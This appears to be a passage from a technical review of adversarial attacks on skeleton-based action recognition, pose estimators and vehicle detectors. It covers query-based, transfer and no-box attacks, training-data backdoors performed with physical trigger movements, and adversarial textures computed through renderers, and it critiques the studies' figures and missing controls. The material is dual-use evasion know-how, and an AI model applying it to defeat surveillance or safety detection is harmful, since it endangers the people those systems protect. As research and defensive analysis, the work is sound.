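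Even if the original figure is right, it describes one pair of models under one set of conditions. An attack transfers when the target model's decision boundary lies close to the surrogate's in the direction of the attack, which can be true of one target and not another. TASAR attacks computed on ST-GCN fooled MS-G3D 64.6% of the time but SkateFormer, a transformer, only 17.2%. Researchers who claim that an attack transfers should therefore report every pair they tried, including the failures.

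### TASAR's explanation and remedy

Diao and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of skeleton attacks to the shape of the surrogate's loss surface. They plotted how the loss changes as a model's weights move in random directions, and found much steeper surfaces for skeleton models than for an image classifier. They reason that if a small change to the surrogate's weights would undo an attack, the attack will probably also fail on another network with quite different weights. Consistent with this, CTR-GCN, a graph network with a smoother loss surface than ST-GCN, was the better surrogate.

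TASAR tries to smooth the surrogate without retraining it:

1. Freeze the surrogate and attach a small network that reads its output scores and adds a correction.
2. Train three versions of this small network, requiring each to keep fitting the data when its weights shift in the most harmful direction.
3. Sample 20 variants of each version and add up the gradients from all 60.
4. Adjust the gradient for movement, so that the attack on one frame takes account of the next.

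The last step needs a simple model of motion, fitted to the clip, that predicts each frame from the one or two before it. Suppose that raising a wrist changes the loss at a rate of 0.2 in frame 5 and −0.5 in frame 6. If the attack treated the frames separately, it would raise the wrist in frame 5 and lower it in frame 6. But if the motion model carries 0.9 of any shift in frame 5 over to frame 6, the combined rate for frame 5 is 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.25, so the attack lowers the wrist in both frames.

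For MS-G3D, which has 12.78 million parameters, the attachment adds only 0.012 million. An earlier method that retrains the whole surrogate needs 255.57 million.

The evidence for the explanation is a correlation across a handful of models, which is weaker than the evidence that TASAR works. Diao and colleagues also attribute MS-G3D's strength as a surrogate partly to its use of both joints and bones. The smoothing is uneven as well. On HDM05, moving the input a distance of 1.0 in a random direction changed ST-GCN's loss by 7.24 before smoothing and 2.31 after, but at a distance of 0.4 the change in loss rose slightly, from 2.06 to 2.27.

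In another test, attacks using a single attached network without the weight shifts transferred from ST-GCN to MS-G3D 58.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for iterated gradient sign. The full procedure reached 64.6%, so the extra averaging and smoothing added only about six points. Most of the gain came from the attachment or the motion adjustment. Diao and colleagues say they left the motion adjustment out of this test, but they may have included it, because the results for three networks with 20 variants each match those of the full attack in the main benchmark to two decimal places.

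TASAR's targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, averaged a 7–9% success rate on NTU, depending on the surrogate model. An attacker who needs a fall to be classified as "drinking" therefore can't rely on transfer.

### BASAR's search from the wrong side

BASAR needs only the target model's top label. It starts with a motion that the model already puts in another class and moves it towards the motion under attack for as long as the label stays wrong. In one dimension, with the original at 0, the boundary at 3 and the starting motion at 10, the search might move to 5, reject 2.5 and settle just above 3. With thousands of coordinates, each round has three steps:

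1. Shift the motion in a random direction at right angles to the line towards the original. This helps the search to get round bends in the boundary.
2. Move part of the way to the original. If the correct label returns, try a shorter step.
3. Restore the bone lengths, bring joint angles within human limits and match the original's acceleration as closely as possible.

The last step keeps the search near the motion manifold, the small region of possible coordinate sequences that contains natural human movement. If the model classifies the repaired motion correctly, the search moves it towards the unrepaired version until the model misclassifies it again.

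Diao and colleagues report that BASAR achieved 100% success on every model and dataset, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. This is almost guaranteed, because the search starts with a misclassified motion and accepts only steps that keep it misclassified. The distance between the final motion and the original is more informative. In untargeted attacks on HDM05, the average position difference was 0.13 for ST-GCN, 0.76 for MS-G3D and 11.53 for SGN, so the attacks counted as successful on SGN changed the motion nearly 90 times as much as those on ST-GCN.

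Whether natural-looking adversarial motions are common also depends heavily on the model. Diao and colleagues count a motion as on the manifold if every frame stays within the limits on bones and joints. In untargeted attacks on HDM05, 99.6% of the motions that fooled ST-GCN were on the manifold, but only 0.1% of those that fooled MS-G3D were. On NTU, the shares were 4.7% for ST-GCN and 0.9% for MS-G3D.

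Fifty people then watched attacked HDM05 motions and chose between the true label and the model's wrong one. They chose the true label 88.1% of the time for attacks on ST-GCN and 67.5% for SGN. Viewers chose the model's label in roughly a third of the SGN trials, so those motions are hard to call adversarial examples.

An extended study, *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022), added a third dataset, Skeletics-152, to the comparison with rival methods. The best rival succeeded in 4.7% of targeted attacks on this dataset, compared with 100% for BASAR. The gap is less impressive than it looks because BASAR can start from a motion that already has the chosen label.

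### ISAAC-K and the price of a query

Each query takes time and may attract attention. *Bones of Contention* (Cao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents ISAAC-K, an attack designed to use fewer queries. It also receives only the top label from the target model, but it uses a local surrogate to choose which joints to change. Grad-CAM ranks the joints by their influence on the surrogate's prediction, and the attack selects the top 18 of 25 joints for 3D skeletons or 12 of 17 for 2D ones.

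ISAAC-K then picks a direction in which every selected coordinate moves up or down by the same amount. A binary search finds how far the skeleton must move in that direction before the label changes. The attack then flips the signs of blocks of coordinates and keeps a flip if it shortens that distance. Throughout, it keeps each bone within 10% of its original length. If the changes in two consecutive frames point in different directions, it blends the later change with the earlier one.

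Cao and colleagues limited both ISAAC-K and a modified BASAR to 2,000 queries and a change of at most 0.4 per coordinate. The table shows the results of untargeted attacks on 3D skeletons from NTU.

| Target model | BASAR success | BASAR average queries | ISAAC-K success | ISAAC-K average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 93% | 135 | 100% | 20 |
| MS-G3D | 89% | 92 | 99% | 27 |
| Hyperformer | 64% | 49 | 89% | 28 |
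| SkateFormer | 60% | 94 | 88% | 75 |

The average query counts leave out failed attempts, which makes an attack that fails on difficult clips look more efficient than it is. BASAR's average is lowest against Hyperformer, a transformer on which it failed more than a third of the time. If every failed attempt had used all 2,000 queries, the averages on Hyperformer would be about 750 for BASAR and 245 for ISAAC-K.

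The bound of 0.4 is 40 cm if the coordinates are in metres, or two fifths of the whole range if Cao and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Either way, it allows far larger shifts than CIASA's 0.012, although the attack may not use all of it, and the largest change in one published example is 0.17. The large bound is probably a major reason the query counts are low. Narrowing an interval of 0.4 down to 0.001 by halving takes nine queries, so an attack that finishes in 20 can have tried only a few directions. Cao and colleagues compared their chosen joints with random joints, but a comparison with random directions would show how much the search contributes.

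In a study with 80 people, 92.5% of the answers still gave attacked motions their original label. When participants saw an attacked motion beside the clean one and had to pick the real one, only 32% chose correctly. Guessing would have given about 50%, which suggests that participants could tell the two apart but preferred the wrong one, or that they were careless.

Targeted attacks remained difficult. When the attack had to start from a randomly chosen motion and could not swap it for a better one, ISAAC-K succeeded in 19–31% of attempts on 2D skeletons. Under the same rule, BASAR succeeded in 5–30%, well below the 100% reported in its own paper.

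### Attacks with no access to the model

Two methods never query the target model. In *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker has only unlabelled skeleton sequences. An ordinary surrogate classifier needs labels to train, so the attacker instead trains an encoder, a network that turns each sequence into a list of features. The attacker makes two altered copies of each clip, for example by jittering the joints or cropping the clip in time. The encoder learns to give the two copies similar features and other clips less similar ones. Similar actions should then get similar features.

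The attack sorts the features into clusters and discards those nearest to the clip under attack, since they may contain the same action. It then pushes the clip away from its original features and towards the centres of the remaining clusters. The loss to maximise is

L = −log( exp(similarity to the original) / sum of exp(similarity to each distant centre) )

If a perturbed clip has a similarity of 0.9 to its original and −0.2 and 0.1 to two distant centres, L is about −0.25. When the attack changes those similarities to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, L rises to 0.84. TASAR takes its motion adjustment from this work, which uses it to keep the attack close to natural movement.

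Crossing from one cluster to another is not guaranteed to change the target model's label. Lu and colleagues report successful attacks on several models across HDM05 and both versions of NTU, but Cao and colleagues consider the success rate too low for the attack to be effective. "No access" also slightly overstates the attacker's limits, because the attacker works with unlabelled clips from the test data, which have the same joint layout and recording conditions as the clips under attack.

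ISAAC-N is a much simpler attack. Cao and colleagues observed that most actions in NTU's 120-class version happen in the upper body, so they replaced the lower body with one that was sitting, crouching, kneeling or half kneeling. This changed the predicted label in 5–37% of cases across six graph networks, without querying them. ST-GCN was the most resistant, at 5–7%, and MS-G3D the least, at 33–37%. These figures seem to exclude clips the models already misclassified, because ST-GCN's ordinary error rate on this data is about 18%.

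If the replacement alone fails, a query-based search can follow. Perturbing only the new lower body raised success to 34–94% and took 112–218 queries on average. Perturbing every joint raised it to 97–99% and took 35–73 queries. The replacement doesn't appear to reduce the number of queries when every joint is perturbed. Against ST-GCN, this version needed about 58 queries, while ISAAC-K needed 23 on the same dataset.

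### Is a swapped body an adversarial example?

An attack that changes a person's posture can still be adversarial by the usual definition, which doesn't require the change to be small. Someone altered the input on purpose, the model misread it, and a viewer would presumably still see a person drinking. Cao and colleagues defend the attack by arguing that a robust model should recognise drinking whether the person stands, sits or kneels.

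The simplest version of ISAAC-N, however, does not compute its changes against a model. It puts the same crouching legs onto every clip, and some predicted labels change. This is closer to an ordinary failure to generalise, where the model learned some actions mainly from people in one posture and does poorly with another. The swap shows that the legs influence the predicted label more than they should for an action performed with the arms, but it does not show that the model ignores the arms.

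The splice may cause some of the errors. A real person who crouches to drink also leans and shifts their weight, so the model may misclassify a standing torso on crouching legs for reasons unrelated to the action. The right control would be recordings of people performing the actions while seated or crouching. If the models fail on those too, they need more varied training data even if no one attacks them.

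The correct label can also become debatable. In a targeted version of the test, Cao and colleagues took the legs from clips labelled "sit" and counted a success when the model predicted "sit". The replacement alone succeeded in up to 14% of cases, but a person who drinks while sitting is doing both things. Viewers rated ISAAC-N's motions well for naturalness, but those ratings don't establish which action they saw. When evaluating a system, the swap is best treated as a test of whether the model can handle new postures, with its success rate kept separate from those of attacks that search for a weakness.

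### What the attacker has to reach

The table compares untargeted attacks. The BASAR and ISAAC-K figures are those measured by Cao and colleagues on 3D NTU skeletons, across eight models.

| Attack | Access to target model | Average queries | Data or tools needed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIASA, transferred to 2s-AGCN | none | 0 | trained surrogate, other clips for the discriminator | 88.4% originally, 3.4% in the later benchmark |
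| TASAR | none | 0 | trained surrogate, labelled training data | 35.5% on average |
| BASAR | top label | 49–172 | a motion with another label | 60–97% |
| ISAAC-K | top label | 20–75 | surrogate for choosing joints | 88–100% |
| No-box attack | none | 0 | unlabelled motions | low, according to Cao and colleagues |
| ISAAC-N, swap only | none | 0 | a clip in another posture | 5–37% |

All six change joint coordinates directly, so "no access" means only no access to the model. The attacker must still be able to alter the skeleton data after the pose estimator or depth sensor produces it. Cao and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which an attacker intercepts and replaces skeletons that a system uploads to a cloud server. Such an attacker could also replace the whole sequence with a recording of someone standing still, which needs no surrogate model and no queries. An adversarial skeleton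 is therefore useful only if something else, such as a guard who watches the skeleton or the video, would expose that substitution.

ISAAC-N comes closest to an attack that a person could carry out without altering the data, since anyone can crouch or kneel. Cao and colleagues suggest this, but they tested the idea by splicing skeleton files, without filming new video or running pose estimation.

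## From skeleton to video and back through a pose estimator

An attacker who cannot access the joint coordinates inside a camera system has to change the scene or the video so that the pose estimator produces a misleading skeleton. Liu and colleagues turned CIASA's perturbed skeletons into video and measured how much of the attack survived. Mroczek and Kepski (2026) perturbed the video itself in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition Models*.

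### CIASA through rendered video

The first experiment had four steps:

1. CIASA perturbed skeleton sequences from NTU's cross-view test set, using the advanced mode, which allows large changes far from the trunk.
2. A graphics program animated a human figure with each perturbed sequence. The program can vary the body, clothes, background and lighting.
3. VNect, a pose estimator that recovers 3D joints from a single ordinary camera, extracted a new skeleton sequence from the video.
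4. ST-GCN, the model that CIASA had attacked, classified the new sequence.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues sent the unaltered skeletons through the same rendering and pose estimation. Rendering was slow, so they used 240 randomly chosen sequences.

| Skeletons given to ST-GCN | Sequences | Accuracy | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinect skeletons, unaltered | full test set | 88.3% | |
| VNect skeletons from unaltered motion | 240 | 53.3% | 128 |
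| VNect skeletons from perturbed motion | 240 | 38.9% | about 93 |

The last count is approximate because no whole number out of 240 gives 38.9%. The figure matches 93 out of 239, so perhaps one video failed.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the experiment with a "throw" sequence. After rendering and pose estimation, ST-GCN still classified the unaltered version as "throw", but it classified the perturbed one as "back pain", which was not CIASA's target label. They accept that the attack had become untargeted. They do not say how many of the 240 sequences received the target label, so the experiment gives no evidence that an attacker could choose the label.

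### What the 14-point drop can support

Accuracy fell by 14.4 percentage points. Both runs used the same 240 actions, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop depends on how many sequences went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. The first number must exceed the second by about 35, but Liu and colleagues report neither. If the runs had been independent, the interval would be roughly 6 to 23 points. The table shows three possibilities for the paired runs.

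| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | 95% interval for the drop | Share of the 128 correct sequences that the attack spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 10 to 19 points | 27% |
| 78 | 43 | 6 to 23 points | 61% |
| 128 | 93 | 3 to 27 points | 100% |

The middle row shows the average result if the runs were unrelated. The real result is probably closer to the first row, since an action that is easy to recognise in one version is likely to be easy in the other. The interval excludes zero in all three rows, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The attack success rate, measured over the sequences that ST-GCN originally classified correctly, could still be almost anything above 27%.

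The loss without any attack is much larger, at 35 points. Chance cannot explain this either, because accuracy on a random sample of 240 should be within about four points of the 88.3% measured on the full test set. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to inaccurate joints from VNect. The rendering may also have removed some detail, and ST-GCN was trained on Kinect skeletons, which have different kinds of errors. NTU includes ordinary video of every action, so running VNect on that footage would have shown how much of the loss came from the rendering.

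This makes the result hard to apply to a working system. In the experiment, the recogniser misclassified unaltered motion 47% of the time, and the attack raised this to 61%. Nobody would install a recogniser that made so many errors without an attack. An operator would more likely train the recogniser on skeletons from the same pose estimator that the system uses. That would raise the accuracy on unaltered motion, but it could make the attack weaker or stronger.

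### Missing comparisons

The most important omission is a control with equally large but ordinary leg movement. If the coordinates are in metres, the advanced mode could shift the feet by up to 25 cm in each direction, and any foot movement of that size might make ST-GCN misclassify the action. Swapping the legs alone, as in ISAAC-N, changed ST-GCN's label in 5–7% of cases. Unusual leg positions might also make VNect less accurate, which would lower ST-GCN's accuracy further even if no adversarial pattern reached it.

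A suitable control would be to take smooth leg movements from other clips, scale them to the same size and run them through the same rendering and pose estimation. If accuracy fell to around 39% again, the gradient calculation would have contributed nothing. If it stayed near 53%, almost the whole drop would be due to the attack.

Liu and colleagues also do not report ST-GCN's accuracy on the same perturbed skeletons before rendering. This accuracy may have been close to zero, since CIASA fooled ST-GCN nearly every time in its basic mode. If so, converting the skeletons to video and back undid more than a third of the attacks, but this is a guess.

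The classifier was also the one that CIASA had attacked. Against an unknown camera system, the attack would have to work both through video and on a different model, and this result and the separate one on 2s-AGCN are not enough to calculate that combined success rate. The people in the videos were computer-generated, so they followed their skeletons exactly in every frame, which a human performer cannot do.

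### The pose estimator as a filter

A pose estimator preserves some changes in a movement and loses others, and the most obvious factor is the size of the change. The table converts three of CIASA's bounds to pixels for a person 1.70 m tall, assuming that the coordinates are in metres and the movement is parallel to the image.

| Bound | Size | Person 400 pixels tall | Person 100 pixels tall |
|---|---|---|---|
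| 0.012, basic mode | 1.2 cm | 2.8 pixels | 0.7 pixels |
| 0.04, localized mode | 4 cm | 9.4 pixels | 2.4 pixels |
| 0.25, feet in advanced mode | 25 cm | 59 pixels | 15 pixels |

Movement towards the camera is even harder to detect. If a hand 50 cm from the centre of the view moves 1.2 cm closer to a camera 3 m away, it shifts in the image by the equivalent of about 0.2 cm, or half a pixel for the larger figure. CIASA perturbs all three coordinates of each joint, so much of a small perturbation may barely be visible in the video.

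Estimators that recover 3D joints from one camera typically misplace them by several centimetres. The basic mode's largest bound is smaller than that error, while the advanced mode's bound for the feet is several times larger. This is probably why Liu and colleagues chose the advanced mode for their videos. They had the skeleton behind every rendered frame, so they could have measured VNect's error exactly, but they report only that the recovered skeletons generally followed the original motion.

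Comparing sizes joint by joint can mislead, however, because an attack adds up over many coordinates. Suppose a linear model reads n coordinates with equally large weights w. An attack that moves each coordinate by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by n·w·ε. Independent errors of typical size σ partly cancel and change it by about √n·w·σ. The attack is therefore stronger than the errors by a factor of

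√n · ε / σ

With ε at 1.2 cm and σ at 5 cm, the ratio ε√n/σ is 0.24 for one coordinate (n = 1) and 2.4 for a hundred. Independent errors alone would therefore not hide a small perturbation spread over a long sequence.

Pose estimation errors are rarely independent. An estimator that puts a wrist too far left in one frame will usually do the same in the next. If the hundred errors come in blocks of 25 that all push the score the same way, the factor falls from 2.4 to 0.48. Estimators may also remove the perturbation itself by smoothing the motion. Averaging a coordinate over three frames shrinks a shift that alternates between +1 cm and −1 cm to a third of its size, but leaves a steady shift of 1 cm unchanged. CIASA has an advantage here because Liu and colleagues modelled its acceleration penalty on the one in VNect, so its motion is already smooth and VNect has less to remove.

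Zheng and colleagues used a similar filter as a defence. They made 50 copies of each attacked skeleton, added random noise to each copy, smoothed it over five or seven frames, and combined the classifier's outputs. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, or 1 cm if the coordinates are in metres. The attacks had almost always fooled HCN, but with the defence it classified 62.0% of the untargeted attacks and 79.4% of the targeted ones correctly on NTU's cross-view split. Without the defence, it classified 91.1% of ordinary skeletons correctly. With the defence, 2s-AGCN classified 51.0% of the untargeted attacks and 60.8% of the targeted ones correctly.

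Noise and smoothing can therefore undo many attacks, and they seem to undo targeted attacks more easily. This agrees with the rendered "throw" sequence, which lost its target label but was still misclassified. The comparison is rough because a camera system processes each frame once instead of combining 50 copies. Zheng and colleagues also did not use adaptive attacks, which are recomputed to survive the defence.

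An attacker could prepare for a pose estimator by averaging the perturbation's effect over many simulated joint errors, which would be the skeleton version of expectation over transformation. CIASA's loss includes neither VNect nor a model of its errors, so the rendered-video result does not show how well an attack designed for a pose estimator might work.

### Attacking the video frames

The OKS Attack of Mroczek and Kepski works directly on the video, adding noise to each frame until the pose estimator's predicted joints move away from their original positions. The attacker sees only these predictions and needs no access to the estimator's parameters. Most earlier attacks on pose estimators used still images, and few researchers checked how the attacks affected action recognition.

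The name comes from Object Keypoint Similarity, a standard measure of how closely two poses match. For each visible joint, it computes

exp( −d² / (2s²κ²) )

and averages the results. Here d is the distance between the two positions of the joint, s is the size of the person in the image, and κ is a constant that allows more error for some joints than others. If s·κ is 10 pixels, a joint that is 5 pixels off scores 0.88, one that is 10 pixels off scores 0.61, and one that is 20 pixels off scores 0.14.

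For each frame, the attack works as follows:

1. Run the estimator on the clean frame and keep its pose as the reference.
2. Add strong random noise to find a direction in which the pose changes a lot.
3. Try 30 random changes to the current noise that keep its overall size the same, and choose the one whose pose is least similar to the reference.
4. Take a small further step that changes the size of the noise, then repeat from step 3, for 15 rounds in all.
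5. Use the finished noise as the starting point for the next frame.

The score in step 3 weights similarity to the current frame's clean pose by 0.9 and similarity to the previous frame's by 0.1. The attack may use up to 2 + 2 × 15 × 30 = 902 queries per frame, or 54,120 for a 60-frame clip. ISAAC-K needed only 20–75 queries for a whole skeleton sequence, but it queried the recognition model and changed the joints directly. The query count matters less if the attacker has a copy of the pose estimator. Mroczek and Kepski used publicly available estimators, which anyone can run offline as often as they like.

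Mroczek and Kepski limited the change in each pixel to 10, apparently on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The reported average distortion works out to about 8 levels per pixel, so much of each frame must have changed by nearly the maximum. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell to around 0.7. They call the noise visually limited, but at that level it would probably look like grain, and they did not ask viewers whether they noticed it.

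### How much the noise itself explains

The tests used Penn Action, a dataset of sports videos in 15 classes. Four pose estimators supplied joint positions to PoseC3D, a recognition model that turns them into heat maps over time. PoseC3D had not been trained on Penn Action, so Mroczek and Kepski matched its labels to the dataset's classes. As a control, they added random noise under the same limits.

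| Pose estimator | Clean accuracy | Random noise | OKS Attack | Drop under attack | Drop beyond random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.03% | 78.06% | 72.85% | 6.18 points | 5.21 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.52% | 72.38% | 66.30% | 7.22 points | 6.08 points |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.80% | 72.53% | 69.87% | 6.93 points | 2.66 points |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.73% | 65.33% | 57.87% | 13.86 points | 7.46 points |

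The control matters most for the two YOLO-Pose models. Random noise accounts for 62% of the drop on the medium model and 46% on the small one, compared with about 16% for the other two estimators. Subtracting the effect of noise leaves a drop of 2.7 to 7.5 points from the attack itself. Mroczek and Kepski describe the control as "query-matched" but don't explain what the queries were for. If they tried many random patterns and kept the most harmful, the control was itself a crude attack, and the last column understates the real attack's advantage over ordinary noise.

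The differences are also small in absolute numbers. All six YOLO-Pose accuracies correspond to whole numbers out of 375, which is presumably the number of videos. On the medium model, PoseC3D classified 272 videos correctly with random noise and 262 with the attack. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy of about −4 to +9 percentage points, which includes zero. The true interval is probably narrower because both runs used the same videos. The attack also lowered accuracy more than random noise did on all four estimators.

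The drop in accuracy understates how often the label changed. For ResNet-50, Mroczek and Kepski report the average pose similarity for all videos, for those whose label changed and for those whose label stayed the same. Assuming that every video counts equally, these averages imply a fooling rate of about 19%, roughly three times the drop in accuracy.

Labels changed mostly in videos where the clean pose was already poor. With ResNet-50, the clean pose's average similarity to the human annotations was 0.62 in videos whose label changed and 0.76 in the rest. With MobileNetV2, the averages were 0.47 and 0.76. Mroczek and Kepski say that the attack also damaged poses more in the videos whose label changed, which is true for ResNet-50 but not for MobileNetV2, where similarity fell by 0.123 in those videos and 0.134 in the others. A tester should report the quality of the clean poses, because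 the same attack may look much stronger on blurred or crowded footage.

The drop in pose similarity is also a poor predictor of the drop in recognition accuracy. The attack lowered pose similarity by 0.115 on the small YOLO-Pose model and by 0.132 on ResNet-50, but accuracy fell more than twice as much with YOLO-Pose. This makes sense because the search optimises only for joint movement and doesn't use the action PoseC3D recognises. An attacker who wanted a particular label would have to add the recognition model to the search.

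### Losing the person before the joints

ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 work in two stages. A detector draws a box around the person, and the pose estimator then locates the joints inside the box. The attack often made the detector miss the person. The average number of lost detections per video rose from 4.9 to 16.3 with ResNet-50 and from 8.6 to 21.6 with MobileNetV2.

To separate the two stages, Mroczek and Kepski gave the pose estimator boxes that the noise could not affect. The table shows how much average pose similarity fell.

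| Source of the box | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on attacked frames | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| Detector on clean frames | 0.054 | 0.085 |
| Human annotation | 0.041 | 0.071 |

With boxes from clean frames, the damage fell by 59% for ResNet-50 and 43% for MobileNetV2, so much of the damage to pose estimation came from disrupting person detection. A system that carries a person's box forward when the detector misses a frame might prevent some of it. Mroczek and Kepski didn't test such a system or report action recognition accuracy with boxes from clean frames. The noise may have been less effective in these tests because it was developed against the full pipeline, and an attack aimed only at the joints might do more damage.

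The OKS Attack does not require a movement that a person can perform, but the attacker must edit the video between the camera and the pose estimator. It also computes new noise for every frame, which no printed pattern could reproduce. Mroczek and Kepski leave physical versions to future work.

### Has anyone performed an adversarial movement?

There appears to be no published study in which people performed a computed adversarial movement in front of a camera. Zheng and colleagues describe an attacker who kicks a person under a surveillance camera while the system classifies the action as "drinking water", but neither they nor Liu and colleagues tested a movement with a performer. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues found only one physical attack on action recognition, which used flickering light.

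A performer would have to get both the positions and the timing right. CIASA computes a separate shift for every joint in every frame, so at 30 frames a second, someone who starts a leg movement half a second late is 15 frames behind the perturbation. Zheng and colleagues limit the changes, for example to 6–12 degrees in each joint angle, which keeps the movement possible for a human body. The movement is still not easy to repeat accurately, and an ordinary person may vary by that much between two attempts at the same kick.

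The closest experiment tested a different kind of attack, a backdoor, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. In *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), a separate group from the one above, inserted an extra movement into a small share of the training skeletons and changed those clips' labels to a target such as "drink water". A model trained on this data tends to give the target label to anyone who makes the extra movement, whatever else they are doing. The trigger movements were nodding, bending sideways and crossing the hands in front of the body.

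Zheng, Yu and colleagues used a Kinect V2 depth camera to record people performing the triggers. The table compares these recordings with triggers inserted into NTU skeleton files, for models trained on NTU with 1% or 2% of the data poisoned. The trigger in the table is bending sideways, and an attack succeeds if the model gives the target label.

| Recognition model | 1% poisoned, inserted | 1% poisoned, performed | 2% poisoned, inserted | 2% poisoned, performed |
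|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperformer | 88.4% | 81.6% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| CTR-GCN | 85.7% | 69.8% | 89.9% | 88.7% |
| INFO-GCN | 92.5% | 77.8% | 99.2% | 90.0% |

Success rates were 1 to 16 points lower when people performed the movements than when the test used files. The new recordings also differed from NTU in other ways, so performing the movements may not explain the whole drop. Nodding, a much smaller movement, worked less well. When people performed it, it succeeded 36–42% of the time at 1% and 67–71% at 2%. This is consistent with the sensor capturing large movements more reliably than small ones, though it is only one comparison.

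These success rates are weak evidence about adversarial examples, which don't alter the training data. A backdoor attacker can choose a convenient movement and train the model to respond to it, while an attacker using adversarial examples must find a movement to which the model already responds wrongly. The test also used a depth sensor, which measures distance directly, so it provides no evidence about recovering joints from ordinary video.

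The design of the triggers could still help someone test an adversarial movement. Zheng, Yu and colleagues randomly varied the duration and extent of each trigger in the poisoned clips, so that the model would respond even when a performer was slow or imprecise. CIASA or a similar attack could average its loss over the same kinds of variation and search for a movement that works even when a person performs it badly.

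## Computing an adversarial texture through a renderer

Texture attacks already average over variations in this way. They can also calculate each variation more exactly than a skeleton attack can, because a renderer follows known rules. For each pixel, the renderer finds which point on the object is visible, looks up that point's colour in the texture map and adjusts it for the light. An attacker can work backwards through these rules to calculate how each texture colour affects the recognition model's output.

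### From the output back to the texture

By the chain rule, the gradient for a texture colour x is its effect on each pixel Iₚ times that pixel's effect on the loss J, added up over all pixels:

∂J/∂x = Σₚ (∂J/∂Iₚ) · (∂Iₚ/∂x)

A texture point on the far side of the object affects no pixels, so its gradient in that view is zero.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the renderer's part can be very simple. For a fixed pose and fixed lighting,

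image = Mx + b

where x now lists all the texture colours, M holds the weight of each texture colour in each pixel, and b covers everything that doesn't depend on the texture, such as the background. If a pixel falls halfway between two texture points and the light there is at 80% of full strength, its row of M contains 0.4 for each of those points and zero for the rest. Athalye and colleagues modified an ordinary renderer to return the texture coordinates behind each pixel. This gave them M without having to differentiate the renderer itself, but they had to recompute M and b for every new pose.

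The formula describes a simple renderer. The relation between texture colours and image colours becomes non-linear when light bounces from one painted panel to another, because this multiplies two texture colours together, or when the camera applies a contrast curve.

Expectation over transformation applies this calculation to many random views v, each with its own pose, distance, lighting and background. It looks for the altered texture x′ that maximises

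E[ log P(y | image(x′, v)) − λ · ‖LAB(image(x′, v)) − LAB(image(x, v))‖ ]

Here E is the average over views, P is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label y, and λ is the weight of a penalty for visible change. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The penalty depends on differences between rendered images, so changing a part of the object that rarely faces the camera adds little to it.

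Athalye and colleagues estimated the average from 40 views at each step. Finding new poses was slow, so they reused up to 32 views from the previous step. They computed 200 textures, with 20 random target labels for each of 10 objects, and tested each texture on 100 new simulated views. The classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average, but the standard deviation was 21.7 points, so some textures did much worse. The average was 96.4% for flat images that they rotated, rescaled and otherwise distorted, and the visible change was far smaller. In general, a wider range of views requires a larger perturbation. They used the same method to make their well-known 3D-printed turtle, adding camera noise and printing errors to the simulation.

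### One texture point in three views

Suppose an attacker wants to lower a detector's confidence score for a car, and one texture point currently has a red value of x = 0.50. Three hypothetical views show this point under different light.

| View | Red value of the pixel | Change in confidence per unit of pixel value | Gradient for the texture point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.8x + 0.10 = 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.8 × 0.50 = +0.40 |
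| Side | 0.5x + 0.05 = 0.30 | +0.40 | 0.5 × 0.40 = +0.20 |
| Rear | 0.4x + 0.20 = 0.40 | −0.90 | 0.4 × (−0.90) = −0.36 |

Less red would lower the confidence in the front and side views, while more red would lower it in the rear view. The average gradient is +0.08, so with a step size of 0.5, the attack lowers x from 0.50 to 0.46. Confidence then falls by about 0.016 in the front view and 0.008 in the side view but rises by 0.014 in the rear view.

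Without the rear view, the average would be +0.30 and the step would be almost four times as large. An attack computed only from the front and side views would progress faster but make the car easier to detect from behind. In a full texture, the attack can compensate by changing other points visible only in the rear view.

### Mesh renderers

Most texture attacks on vehicles start with a mesh, a model of the surface made of small triangles. A mesh renderer projects the triangles onto the image and looks up their colours, so each pixel can be traced to exact points on the texture. It is also fast. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.116 seconds for one forward and backward pass on a data-centre graphics processor, before adding its own improvements.

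The main drawbacks are that the attack needs an accurate mesh of the target and leaves out how the object interacts with its surroundings. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *DTA* that the differentiable renderers in earlier attacks drew only the vehicle, which the attacker then pasted onto a separate background. The car therefore cast no proper shadow on the road, its paint did not reflect the scene, and its windscreen was not transparent. The detector may react to these errors, in which case the attack adapts to images that a camera would not produce.

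### Learning to imitate a game engine

Game engines render shadows, glass and weather much better than differentiable renderers do, but they don't usually provide gradients. CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, is the usual choice in this research. An attacker can work without gradients, as in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020), which used a discrete search to find mosaic patterns. An attacker can also train a neural network to imitate the engine and take gradients from the network.

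*CAMOU* (Zhang et al., 2019) trained one network to imitate the simulator and the detector together by predicting the detection score that a camouflage would receive. The attack alternated between improving this network and searching for the camouflage with the lowest predicted score. The attacker needs no access to the inside of either program, but because the network doesn't separate their effects, a new detector would require new training even if the car and the scenes stayed the same. The search may also find patterns that exploit the network's errors, which is presumably why the training continues throughout.

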